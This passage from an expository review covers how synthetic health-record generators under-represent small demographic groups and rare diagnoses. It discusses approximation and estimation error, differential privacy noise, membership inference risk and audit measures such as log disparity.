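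Users who have no particular prediction in mind can compare the real and synthetic datasets directly. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. If 5% of real Black patients and 8% of synthetic Black patients have a condition, the distance is 3 percentage points, because 3% of the synthetic Black patients would have to change category to match the real proportions.

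### Too simple a model, or too few records

Andrey and colleagues divide a generator's errors into two main types. Approximation error arises when the model is too simple to represent a group's distribution, however much data it gets. Estimation error arises when the model could represent the distribution but has too few records to learn it accurately.

Approximation error appears in the running example if the condition instead occurs in 5% of the 7,100 White patients and 10% of the 800 Black patients, with everyone else left out. A Bayesian network with no path between ethnicity and the condition has to give both groups the same rate. The rate that fits the data best is the pooled one, (355 + 80) / 7,900, or 5.5%. This is half a percentage point too high for White patients and 4.5 points too low for Black patients. More data would not reduce these errors, because the pooled rate would still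 be 5.5% with a million patients in the same proportions.

A model can also be too simple for one group and adequate for another. If a drug raises blood pressure in only one group, and only in people in that group who have kidney disease, the group's blood pressure table needs two parents, the drug and the disease. A network that allows only one parent per attribute will model blood pressure in that group inaccurately.

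Estimation error is a matter of numbers. Go back to the original example, in which the true rate is 5% in every group. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured in $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 0.26 percentage points for 7,100 White patients and 0.77 for 800 Black patients. In 95 out of 100 datasets like this one, the recorded rate would fall between about 4.5% and 5.5% for White patients and between 3.5% and 6.5% for Black patients. The generator learns whichever rate the dataset happens to contain. Producing a million synthetic Black patients would reproduce that rate very precisely and bring it no closer to the truth.

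The problem grows as the generator learns finer detail. If 20% of people with the condition develop a complication, the standard error of that figure is 2.1 percentage points for the 355 White cases and 6.3 for the 40 Black cases. Each parent variable added to a table splits the records further. Three yes-or-no parents create eight combinations, which leaves about 890 White patients per combination but only 100 Black patients. A richer model therefore reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, and the increase is larger for the smaller group.

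### Experiments with known distributions

Real datasets mix these causes, so Andrey and colleagues first built artificial populations whose true distributions they knew. Each person had six yes-or-no attributes, including membership of group 0 or group 1. The researchers drew ten random sets of probabilities, adapted each to four settings and sampled 40,000 records each time.

| Setting | Share of people in group 1 | Most parents any attribute needs: group 0 | Group 1 |
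| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Fewer samples | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Higher complexity | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Double disadvantage | 10% | 2 | 3 |

When group 1 shrank from 20,000 people to about 4,000, every method copied it less accurately than group 0, even PrivBayes with almost no privacy noise. In that case the gap always went against the minority, but it never exceeded one percentage point, so the practical harm was tiny. In the base setting, where the groups were equal in size, which group the gap favoured depended on the random probabilities.

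Complexity had an effect separate from group size. MST, whose tree allows each attribute only one parent, rarely showed a gap between the groups in the base setting, where it was too simple to model either group well. In the higher-complexity setting, it nearly always did worse on group 1. For methods with approximation error, the effects of size and complexity added up, and the gap was widest in the double-disadvantage setting.

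The result for AIM is harder to explain with two types of error alone. Without privacy noise, AIM copied both groups about equally well in the higher-complexity setting, so it could represent group 1. Yet its gap was larger under double disadvantage than with fewer samples alone. Andrey and colleagues suspect the step in which the algorithm decides which attributes to link. When 90% of the records come from group 0, the algorithm chooses a structure that suits group 0 and applies it to group 1 as well. Giving each group its own model reduced the double-disadvantage gap to about the level seen with fewer samples, which supports this explanation.

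### Census records

Andrey and colleagues ran a test with nearly 490,000 real records of Black and White people in five states, taken from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. In each of ten runs, they trained the generators on 80% of the records, including roughly 18,000 Black men, and produced 500,000 synthetic records. They also trained a model to predict high income from the synthetic records and tested it on real ones.

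The table gives the results for AIM without privacy noise. The error is the total variation distance for pairs of attributes, such as age and education, averaged over all pairs and given in percentage points. The AUROC loss is also in points, so a fall from 0.87 to 0.86 is a loss of 1 point.

| Group | Error, one model for all | Error, own model | AUROC loss, one model for all | AUROC loss, own model |
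| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| White women | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Black men | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Black women | 11.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

With one model for everybody, the error for Black men was nearly four times that for White men. Using a separate model for each group cut the error for Black men by three quarters. The separate models used the same records of Black men, so most of the original error can't have come from a shortage of data. The more likely cause is that the shared model's structure fitted the White majority and left out links that mattered for everyone else. On single attributes, the error for Black men fell from 6.8 to 0.5 when they had their own model, as one would expect if the shared model had been giving them the whole population's averages.

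Separate models reduced the error less for complicated patterns. For combinations of four attributes, the error fell from 32.0 to 19.9 for Black men and from 12.2 to 10.4 for White men. The number of records matters again here, because spreading 18,000 people over all the combinations of four attributes leaves many combinations with almost no records.

More accurate data did not always make a better predictor. Separate models made Black men's records far more accurate, but their AUROC loss stayed about the same. With MST, separate models reduced the error for Black men from 16.0 to 6.9, but their AUROC loss doubled, from 8.0 points to 16.2. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models missed some relationships useful for predicting income that a shared model had captured. A predictor uses only the patterns related to its target, so a generator can improve on average across all pairs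 of attributes and still get those patterns wrong. A better way to choose between generators is therefore to score them on the intended task, separately for each group.

It is unclear how far these results apply to health records. The census data have a dozen attributes and no diagnoses or visits over time, while a hospital record can have thousands of possible codes. All the generators were graphical models, so researchers could determine which patterns each one was able to represent. This is not possible with neural networks, and Andrey and colleagues expect the two types of error to be harder to tell apart in them. Some direct evidence of unequal accuracy does exist for health data. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, cite a finding that records from HealthGAN, a neural generator, resembled the real ones more closely for some sociodemographic groups than for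 others.

### Privacy noise

Hospitals that release synthetic data often want a formal promise that the release won't expose anyone. Differential privacy is the standard one. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one person's record. A generating method $A$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S].$$

With $\epsilon=1$, including one patient can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stricter guarantee. Many methods relax the guarantee slightly by adding a very small probability, $\delta$, to the upper bound.

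The simplest way to meet the differential privacy guarantee is to add random noise to every count taken from the data. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024) set out the usual rules in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is the most that one person can change the count, divided by $\epsilon$. If one patient can appear in several counts, those counts have to share the total $\epsilon$, but counts of separate groups can each use all of it because nobody is in more than one group.

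Suppose a generator needs 20 counts that overlap in this way, such as the number of people with each of 20 diagnoses, and the total $\epsilon$ is 1. Each count gets an $\epsilon$ of 0.05. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so the noise scale is 1/0.05, or 20. That is about 6% of the 355 White cases and 50% of the 40 Black cases. The noisy count of Black cases would be below zero about 7% of the time.

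Noise of 20 cases changes the White rate by about 0.28 percentage points, roughly the same as its standard error of 0.26. It changes the Black rate by 2.5 points, more than three times that group's standard error of 0.77. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error and cuts the effect of the noise to a quarter. Differential privacy therefore distorts rates most for small groups in small datasets, and most health datasets are small compared with a census.

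### Methods that inflate small groups and methods that shrink them

Noise can make a small group larger as well as smaller. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared three private generators and found that they distorted group sizes in opposite directions. One of their datasets had 49,983 real discharge records from Texas hospitals, with 12 attributes including age, sex and race. The task was to predict which patients had stayed a week or longer, and 19.5% of them had.

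PrivBayes evened out the sizes. As $\epsilon$ fell, long stays took up more of the synthetic data, and so did whichever sex was in the minority. Ganev and colleagues trace this to a small repair in the algorithm. A negative number of patients makes no sense, so PrivBayes replaces negative counts with zero. Noise that would have lowered a count below zero disappears, while noise that raises it stays. With a scale of $b$ and a true count of $c$, the repair adds

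$$\frac{b}{2}\,e^{-c/b}$$

to the count on average. When the scale is 20, a cell with 40 patients gains only 1.4, but an empty cell gains 10. A table with 50 empty cells would acquire about 500 patients who never existed. Turning the counts back into proportions then takes that share away from the common combinations.

PATE-GAN did the reverse. It divides the real patients among several discriminators, called "teachers", and trains the generator on a noisy version of their votes. In the running example, each of ten teachers would get about 80 Black patients and four Black cases. Ganev and colleagues varied the share of the minority sex in the Texas data from 50% down to 1%. Below 25%, PATE-GAN barely generated that sex at all, except at the strictest privacy level. The noise may not be the main reason, because PATE-GAN neglected small classes on a different dataset even with no privacy protection,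 and GANs in general have this problem.

The third method, DP-WGAN, adds noise while the network trains. It kept the sexes in proportion when $\epsilon$ was above 0.1. At 0.1 and below, the sizes of the two groups looked random, because the method used up its privacy allowance after a few rounds of training.

Correct proportions did not ensure accurate predictions for small groups. Ganev and colleagues found that predictors trained on the synthetic records generally lost more accuracy for the minority, whether the generator had made that group larger or smaller. The loss in enlarged groups makes sense if many of the extra patients are rounding artefacts. PATE-GAN also created a false link between sex and length of stay when $\epsilon$ was 0.1 or less, even though the researchers had arranged the data so that men and women were equally likely to stay in hospital for a week or longer.

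Larger groups lost accuracy too, which Ganev and colleagues sum up as "everybody gets poorer". In earlier work on private predictors, by contrast, the majority gained while the minority lost.

### Separate models under privacy noise

Under differential privacy, separate models have the advantage that each can use the full $\epsilon$, because people in separate groups don't share a privacy allowance. However, the noise is the same size for every group, so it has a larger relative effect on a group with fewer records. Andrey and colleagues repeated their census test at several levels of privacy. These are AIM's errors for pairs of attributes.

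| $\epsilon$ | White men, one model for all | Black men, one model for all | White men, own model | Black men, own model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 8.1 |

With separate models, going from no noise to $\epsilon=1$ raised the error by one point for White men and by five for Black men. This removed almost all the advantage of a separate model. On combinations of four attributes, the error for Black men was slightly higher with their own model (31.8) than with the shared one (29.6). Their AUROC loss was also higher, at 2.6 points compared with 2.0.

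In the shared model's columns, the error for Black men is strangely lower with noise than without it, but this isn't evidence that noise helps. Andrey and colleagues had to write their own noise-free version of AIM, which uses a different rule for when to stop measuring the data, so privacy isn't the only difference between the top row and the others. PrivBayes has a similar complication, since it can use a more complex network when $\epsilon$ is larger.

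Rosenblatt and colleagues are more optimistic about separate models. They tested three private generators, including AIM and MST, on census data with $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 5. At $\epsilon$ of 1 or more, separate models lowered overall accuracy at predicting employment by at most about 2%, and they reduced the error in each group's averages. Part of the disagreement comes from what the two teams measured. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the majority. Andrey and colleagues also found that separate models improved single attributes at $\epsilon=1$, where the error for Black men fell from 4.0 to 2.1. The deterioration they reported was in more complicated patterns and in the predictor. Some conflict remains, because Rosenblatt and colleagues found that, at small $\epsilon$, AIM handled combinations of three attributes more evenly when each group had its own model.

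Separate models also have to be combined in the right proportions. Rosenblatt and colleagues assume that those proportions are public, as they are for a census, but point out that a particular hospital's may not be. Andrey and colleagues measure the proportions privately, using 1% of the privacy allowance. At $\epsilon=1$ this adds noise with a scale of 100 to each group's size. That is trivial for the 18,000 Black men in the census, but its scale is an eighth of the 800 Black patients in the running example.

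Fewer studies have tested private generators on longitudinal health records, which follow patients over time. Ahmed (2026), in *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records*, warns that heavy noise can erase rare outcomes altogether, and proposes a generator that guarantees them a minimum share of the synthetic records. Each record has a weight so that users can restore the original proportions. Ahmed tested the generator on five sets of 720 simulated patients and found no statistically significant improvement over a simpler private method, even with a loose privacy guarantee. The main setting was $\epsilon=12$, at which one patient's data could in principle make an output about 160,000 times as likely.

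### Rare patients are easier to recognise

Generators copy rare patients less accurately as a group, yet a single rare patient may be the easiest to detect in the synthetic data. Both problems occur because each record has more influence on the model when there are few similar records, which makes the group's statistics unstable and leaves more trace of the person. In the running example, removing one of the 40 Black cases lowers the rate among Black patients by 0.12 percentage points, while removing one of the 355 White cases lowers the rate among White patients by 0.013 points.

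Attackers can exploit this through membership inference, working out whether a person's record was in the training data. *The Data Sharing Paradox of Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a health insurer that already holds a patient's real details. The insurer can estimate how likely that record is under the synthetic distribution, and a suspiciously high likelihood suggests the patient was included. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, inclusion alone reveals the diagnosis. Susser and colleagues add that a generator that follows its training data too closely can reveal the distribution of a small subgroup, which lets others draw inferences about its members.

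Differential privacy limits this risk, but $\epsilon$ is only a ceiling. Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, explain that a typical patient's loss of privacy may be far below it, while an outlier's comes close. For a method that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to averages over $n$ people, they bound the loss for person $i$ by

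$$\epsilon_i \le \frac{w_i\,C}{n\,\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

where $C$ is the most that any record may contribute and $w_i$ is the weight given to this one. Halving an outlier's weight halves the bound.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested whether unusual records are more exposed. Their data included 604 hospital discharge summaries. They fine-tuned a small language model on private text, released its synthetic text and measured how often an attacker could recognise the originals. Without privacy noise, the best attack on patients with at least eight recorded conditions had an AUROC of 0.77 and identified 28% of them with a false positive rate of at most 5%. Unusually worded summaries were harder to recognise than random ones. With noise at $\epsilon=4$, they became slightly easier to recognise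 than random ones, and patients with many conditions were no longer more exposed.

In the discharge summaries, then, whether rare records are easier to attack depends on how rarity is defined. Sun and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on two other datasets, attacking unusual and random records under identical conditions. In European legal documents without noise, the attacker identified 50% of the unusual records and 12% of the random ones. In social media posts about drug side effects, with $\epsilon=4$, the attacker's AUROC was still 0.127 higher for the unusual records, but it could not identify either kind with confidence.

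The absolute AUROCs under privacy noise may be inflated by chance. Sun and colleagues tried 32 ways of scoring each record and reported the best one, as a deliberate worst case. Each test used roughly 50 records from the training data and 50 from outside it, so the best of 32 uninformative scores could reach an AUROC of about 0.6 by chance. Most of their results with noise lie between 0.52 and 0.66.

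Their attempt to predict which records would leak failed. In a typical release with noise, a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, but those records differed from release to release, and neither a record's length nor its unusualness predicted leakage well. The sets of records were too small to detect any but fairly strong relationships. Still, the result suggests that a hospital may not be able to solve the problem by deleting its most unusual patients' records.

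It also complicates the method of Asiaee and colleagues, which scores every record for rarity and gives the rarest less weight. On simulated data with planted outliers, this lowered the attacker's advantage against the most unusual tenth of records from 0.760 to 0.728, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. On a breast cancer dataset, the improvement was modest and appeared only with weaker privacy. Two datasets about income and credit showed no consistent improvement.

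Some studies find little privacy risk. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models preserve privacy. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on MIMIC-IV and tried to make it reveal sensitive diagnoses. When given only a patient's age and other basic details, the generator forecast infectious disease barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55). The AUROC rose to 0.74 when the generator was given the first 50 codes of the patient's record.

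An attacker who has 50 codes already knows a great deal, and some of the improvement comes from ordinary medical inference. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a blood test that often goes with it. In a more troubling case, a 48-year-old had come to the emergency department after falls, and 31% of the generated futures included alcohol abuse, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged such cases for further checks, because the output alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a patient or guessed wrongly about people who fall. The same model generated rare codes less often than they occurred in its training data, which gives some protection to patients who have them but makes the synthetic records less useful for studying their diseases.

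Reducing the weight of rare records forces the same choice. If only the 40 Black cases in the running example received half weight, they would count as 20, and the generator would learn that the condition affects about 2.5% of Black patients instead of 5%. Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce accuracy for minorities. They recommend that whoever releases the data should choose the weights as a matter of policy and publish the results for each subgroup.

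## What different kinds of generator do to rare patients

The graphical models that Andrey and colleagues tested lost small groups at steps that are fairly easy to identify, such as choosing which attributes to link. Neural generators also lose them, but the step depends on the type of model. A GAN may never learn to produce a rare kind of patient, while a next-event model may learn it well enough but fail to generate it because of the sampling settings. The second problem is much easier to fix, since changing a sampling setting doesn't require retraining.

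### GANs and mode collapse

The generating network in a GAN never receives a real record and learns only from the discriminator's scores for its own fakes. In the formula given earlier, real patients appear only in the term $\mathbb{E}[D(x)]$, which the generating network can't change. Its own term, $\mathbb{E}[D(G(z))]$, contains no direct penalty for leaving out a kind of patient. If records of middle-aged White men with heart failure score well, the network can go on producing them. When a generator produces only a few kinds of record, the failure is called mode collapse.

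In principle the discriminator corrects this, because it can learn to recognize a kind of record that appears only among real patients. But when the group is small, this barely improves its accuracy. Suppose a GAN copies the imaginary dataset of 10,000 patients perfectly, except that it replaces the 40 Black patients who have the condition with more of everyone else. Given equal numbers of real and fake records, the best possible discriminator would label 50.2% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If the GAN replaced all 800 Black patients this way, accuracy would rise only to 54%.

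Training in small batches weakens the signal further. In *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five generators and trained them on diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III. Their version of medGAN uses 128 records per batch. In the imaginary dataset, 60% of batches that size would contain no Black patient with the condition. medGAN's discriminator also receives the average of each batch, which helps it detect a lack of variety in the generated records. But a cell that contributes half a record per batch hardly changes that average.

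Rare diagnoses can also disappear in the last step of generation. For each of 6,955 diagnosis codes, medGAN outputs a number and then rounds it, so anything below 0.5 becomes "no diagnosis". If a fifth of the patients in some group have a complication and the network outputs 0.2 for every synthetic patient in that group, none of them will have it.

CTGAN, a GAN for tables from *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019), addresses the neglect of small categories by changing which records its networks are trained on. *CTAB-GAN* (2021), a later variant, describes the procedure. At each step the program picks a column at random, then a category in that column with a probability based on the logarithm of its frequency. It draws a real record from that category and has the generating network produce a fake one for the same category.

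During training, CTGAN chooses categories in proportion to the logarithms of their counts, which differ less than the counts themselves. If a dataset has three ethnic groups of 7,100, 800 and 2,100 patients, and the 800 are Black, the logarithms are 8.9, 6.7 and 7.6. When CTGAN picks the ethnicity column, it therefore chooses Black patients 29% of the time instead of 8%. Oversampling alone would teach the GAN the wrong proportions, but CTGAN learns what records look like within each category, so a user can afterwards request the categories at their real frequencies.

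CTGAN's sampling helps less with combinations of categories. In a ten-column table where the other eight columns are unrelated to ethnicity or the condition, Black patients with the condition would rise from 0.4% of the training draws to about 0.8%. This reduces neglect of the group, but it can't reduce estimation error because the extra draws come from the same 40 people.

### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

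A variational autoencoder is trained to reconstruct every record, so it can't leave out rare patients entirely, but it can still lose the features that make them rare. Encoding a distinction in the latent variables increases the penalty for diverging from the prior, and a distinction that applies to few patients does little to reduce the average reconstruction error. The total loss may therefore be lowest when the model reconstructs members of a small group as members of a larger one.

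Diffusion models also train on every real record, but a small group contributes little to the average error. They have a further problem with few examples. Consider a network that fits its training records $x_i$ perfectly. Given a noisy record $x_t$, its best estimate of the clean one is a weighted average of the training records:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

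When the noise is heavy, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is close to the average patient. As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on the nearest record, and the process ends by reproducing it. Real networks produce new records because they don't fit this formula exactly, but smooth between neighbours. The 7,100 White patients have mostly other White patients as neighbours, but there are only 40 Black cases, so the network may memorise them or fill the gaps with details from other groups.

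Conditional generation can cost diffusion models more variety. Many of them use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the requested attribute. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the attribute ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_0$), and combines the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_0+g\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0).$$

Setting $g=1$ gives ordinary conditional generation. A larger $g$ favours records that display the attribute clearly, roughly by multiplying each record's probability by $p(c\mid x)^{g-1}$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the chance that a patient with record $x$ has attribute $c$.

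Suppose 80% of patients with a disease have a typical ECG, which indicates the disease with 80% probability. The other 20% have an unusual ECG, which indicates it with only 40% probability. With $g=3$, the unusual form falls from 20% of the synthetic cases to about 6%. If the unusual form is more common in women, the synthetic cases will also unintentionally include too few women.

There is much less evidence on how diffusion models affect rare patients than on how GANs do. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, one predictor trained on synthetic X-rays had an AUROC gap of 0.014 between racial groups, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real datasets. Small groups therefore don't always fare worse when a diffusion model generates the data, but this result for X-rays may not apply to tables of rare diagnosis codes.

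### Next-event models

Next-event models, such as TWICE, build a record by predicting one token after another. Training penalises the model by $-\log P$ for each actual event, where $P$ is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of one in ten, 9.2 for one in 10,000, and would be infinite for zero. Training therefore strongly pushes next-event models, unlike GANs, to give some probability to everything in the training data.

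Much of the damage can come later, when a user draws records from the model. Generators commonly discard unlikely tokens at each step, because one absurd event can make the rest of the record unrealistic. *CEHR-GPT* (2024), the forerunner of CEHR-XGPT, describes two ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches $p$. The team generated a million synthetic patients at each of six settings, three for top-k ($k$ = 100, 200 and 300) and three for top-p ($p$ = 90%, 95% and 100%).

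Suppose the next diagnosis has a 95% chance of being one of 100 equally likely common codes, and a 5% chance of being one of 1,000 rare codes. A cut-off of $p=95\%$ removes all the rare codes. Without the cut-off, about 40% of records with ten such diagnoses would include at least one rare code, but with it none will. A rare code can survive if earlier events make it likely, as a transplant does for organ rejection, so the cut-off mainly removes rare codes that the patient's history doesn't predict.

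The same cut-off can remove a whole ethnic group. If the model generates ethnicity itself, with probabilities of 71% for White, 21% for other groups and 8% for Black, no synthetic patient will be Black at $p=90\%$, because White and other add up to 92%. Drawing demographic details from the real data and generating only the rest of the record avoids this. Jiang and colleagues do so for age and sex in one of their models, PromptEHR.

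The benchmark shows how much of the tail of rare diagnoses each generator loses. It counts how many of the 6,955 diagnosis codes appear in 10,000 synthetic patients from each generator. The prevalence score, $R^2$, measures how closely the frequencies of the codes in the synthetic data match those in the real data, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Generator | Type | Codes produced | Share of all codes | Prevalence score |
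| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HALO | next-event | 3,849 | 55% | 0.95 |
| medGAN | GAN | 2,429 | 35% | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 baseline | next-event | 2,244 | 32% | 0.87 |
| PromptEHR | next-event | 1,772 | 25% | 0.87 |
| CorGAN | GAN | 1,467 | 21% | 0.62 |

Part of the shortfall is due to sample size. A random sample of 10,000 real patients would also miss many codes. MIMIC-III has about 46,500 patients, so a code that only one of them has would be absent from such a sample 78% of the time. The differences between generators are more informative, since they all produced the same number of patients.

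medGAN has the highest prevalence score, although it left out about two thirds of the codes. Omitting a code that ten patients have is an error of only 0.02 percentage points, while medGAN's typical error across all codes is 0.14 points, so such omissions barely affect the score. When Jiang and colleagues scored common and rare codes separately, every generator did well on the most common tenth and very poorly on the rarest. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, could also tell medGAN's patients from real ones about 97% of the time. medGAN produced roughly the right number of each common diagnosis but combined them unrealistically.

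PromptEHR's low count is probably due largely to how the team sampled records from it. They used a top-p cut-off of 95% and added twice the logarithm of each code's training frequency to its score. Adding a logarithm to a score multiplies the probability, so if the model gives two codes equal probability for a patient and one is 100 times as common in the training data, the common code becomes 10,000 times as likely as the other. The adjustment was meant to match overall prevalence, but it also makes the model less likely to generate rare diagnoses when the patient's history points to them.

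Next-event models can also fail by memorising. To test privacy audits, Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained one on 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients. Given enough of a training patient's history, it reproduced the next 100 tokens almost perfectly. It did much worse for other patients, and extra history barely helped. Ordinary training would not go this far, but the experiment shows the danger of training a large model on a small group alone.

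### Language models asked to invent patients

A general language model can generate a patient from a one-line request, without any hospital data. Its output depends on the text it learned from and on later training in how to respond. Smolyak and colleagues warn that it may carry over biases from that text. A model asked for "a patient" also tends to give a typical one, so repeating the request 250 times may produce 250 typical patients instead of a sample of the population.

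Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) found something close to this in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and one they call GPT-4-mini, to generate 250 simulated British patients each, without specifying age, sex or ethnicity. They inferred the patients’ sex from their first names.

| | Census, England and Wales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
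| Male | 49% | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| Under 25 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 or over | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest five-year age band | 7% | 59% (ages 35–39) | 71% (ages 45–49) |

GPT-4-mini named 186 of its 250 patients John and gave 211 the surname Smith, and the whole cohort had nine different full names. Neither model produced anyone over 56. Comparing the patients' ages with the census understates the shortage of older patients, since people who need medical care are older than the general population.

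The ethnicity result is less certain. A classifier that estimates ethnicity from names put 74.4% of the GPT-3.5 patients in the White British group, exactly the census share, and none in any Asian or Black group. But many Black people in Britain have surnames like Smith and Johnson, so a name doesn't show that a fictional patient is White. The GPT-4-mini cohort had too few names for the classifier to analyse. Both models are also several generations old, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones. Veenhuizen and O’Malley chose to measure what the models do by default, and a user can easily correct the proportions by specifying each patient's age, sex and ethnicity.

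Correcting the stereotypes within each group is harder. When the researchers had an image generator draw the 18 most common patients, none of the portraits showed obesity, which can be a clinical sign.

### Measuring who is missing

Most audits of group size use log disparity, the logarithm of a group's share in the synthetic data, $p_s$, divided by its share in the real data, $p_r$:

$$\text{log disparity}=\ln\frac{p_s}{p_r}.$$

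The log disparity is zero when the shares are equal. If a group's share falls from 8% to 5%, the log disparity is $\ln(0.05/0.08)$, or about −0.47. Doubling the share gives 0.69 and halving it gives −0.69, so a gain and a loss by the same factor have the same magnitude. If a group disappears, the value is minus infinity.

The measure comes from research on whether clinical trials represent the population. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021) adapted it for synthetic records in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, using odds (the share divided by one minus the share), whereas later work uses shares. For the fall from 8% to 5%, their version gives −0.50. The two versions give similar values for small groups but different values for large ones, so values for a White majority aren't comparable between papers that use different versions.

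Researchers usually sort groups into bands. A group is adequately represented if its synthetic share is between 90% and 111% of its real share, and highly under- or over-represented if it is below 80% or above 125%. Small groups can easily fall outside the adequate band by chance. MIMIC-III has about 920 Asian patients, and splitting them by sex, four age bands and survival gives 16 cells with 58 patients each on average. If a perfect generator produced a dataset the size of MIMIC-III, the share of a 58-patient cell would still fall outside the adequate band about 40% of the time. Bhanot and colleagues guard against this by pairing the measure with a significance test.

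### Audits on MIMIC-III

An earlier team had used HealthGAN to make a synthetic copy of a MIMIC-III study. Bhanot and colleagues examined the copy and found that White and Asian patients were highly over-represented, while Black patients and patients who died were highly under-represented. Under-representing both a demographic minority and a rare outcome is the pattern to expect from mode collapse. But Asian patients were over-represented despite being fewer than Black patients, so a group's small size alone doesn't determine whether a GAN under-represents it.

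Salarian and colleagues compared medGAN, HealthGAN and CTGAN on MIMIC-III, then tested a remedy called MedEqualizer. It finds combinations of sex, race and age with fewer than 150 real patients and adds synthetic records to bring each up to 150. CTGAN can generate records for a chosen group, but the other two can't, so the team trained a separate model on each small group. One filter then rejects new records that fall outside the general range of the real data, and another rejects a whole batch if a simple classifier can distinguish it from real patients too easily. Finally, the generator is retrained on the enlarged dataset.

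The table counts groups in each band before and after the remedy.

| Generator | Adequate | Highly under-represented | Highly over-represented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| medGAN | 31 → 44 | 25 → 12 | 17 → 14 |
| HealthGAN | 25 → 47 (or 38) | 24 → 13 | 26 → 15 |
| CTGAN | 22 → 31 | 21 → 16 | 32 → 26 |

All three improved, but several problems make the size of the improvement uncertain. The paper gives two different final figures for HealthGAN's adequate groups. It also describes Black patients who died as fairly proportionately represented in HealthGAN's output in one passage and highly under-represented in another. The group counts exceed the 40 possible combinations of sex, race and age, so the paper presumably also splits each combination by survival. That split is unclear, because the paper defines the outcome as death within 30 days but reports the implausible overall death rate of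 40.57% mentioned earlier.

A more basic problem with MedEqualizer is that it offsets the generator's under-production of small groups without correcting it, so a better generator would produce too many of these patients. Suppose a group has 60 real patients and MedEqualizer raises it to 150. A generator that copied the enlarged dataset faithfully would give the group 2.5 times its real share, a log disparity of 0.92. To end up in the adequate band, the generator must still under-produce the group by about 60% relative to the enlarged dataset.

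Some of the changes may also have little to do with the extra records. In HealthGAN's output, Black patients who died went from highly under-represented to adequately represented at every age. But the roughly 2,950 Black patients in MIMIC-III average about 370 for each combination of sex and age, so most of those combinations probably didn't qualify for extra records. Retraining a GAN can change its output considerably, and separating that effect from the effect of the extra records would require repeated runs with and without MedEqualizer. Salarian and colleagues leave the effect on predictions to future work.

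### Correct shares and wrong medicine

CTGAN had the fewest adequate groups in the MIMIC-III audit. Too many of its synthetic patients were Black men who died and too few were White patients who survived, perhaps because some of the boost given to small categories in training carried over into the output. Yet CTGAN did well on ethnic shares in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, by Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026). They used two datasets, one of 10,000 people with heart disease risk factors and one of 1,879 people assessed for diabetes. They made 150 synthetic copies of each with five generators, trained random forests on the copies and tested them on real patients.

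BayesBoost is a Bayesian network designed to generate more records of people whose outcomes are hard to predict. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, CopulaGAN is a variant of CTGAN, and DECAF is a GAN that uses a causal graph.

| Training data | AUROC, heart attack | AUROC, diabetes | Ethnic shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.884 | 0.951 | |
| BayesBoost | 0.896 | 0.947 | some minorities nearly doubled |
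| TVAE | 0.869 | 0.900 | some groups missing |
| CTGAN | 0.854 | 0.500 | close to real |
| CopulaGAN | 0.853 | 0.503 | close to real |
| DECAF | 0.798 | 0.512 | some groups missing |

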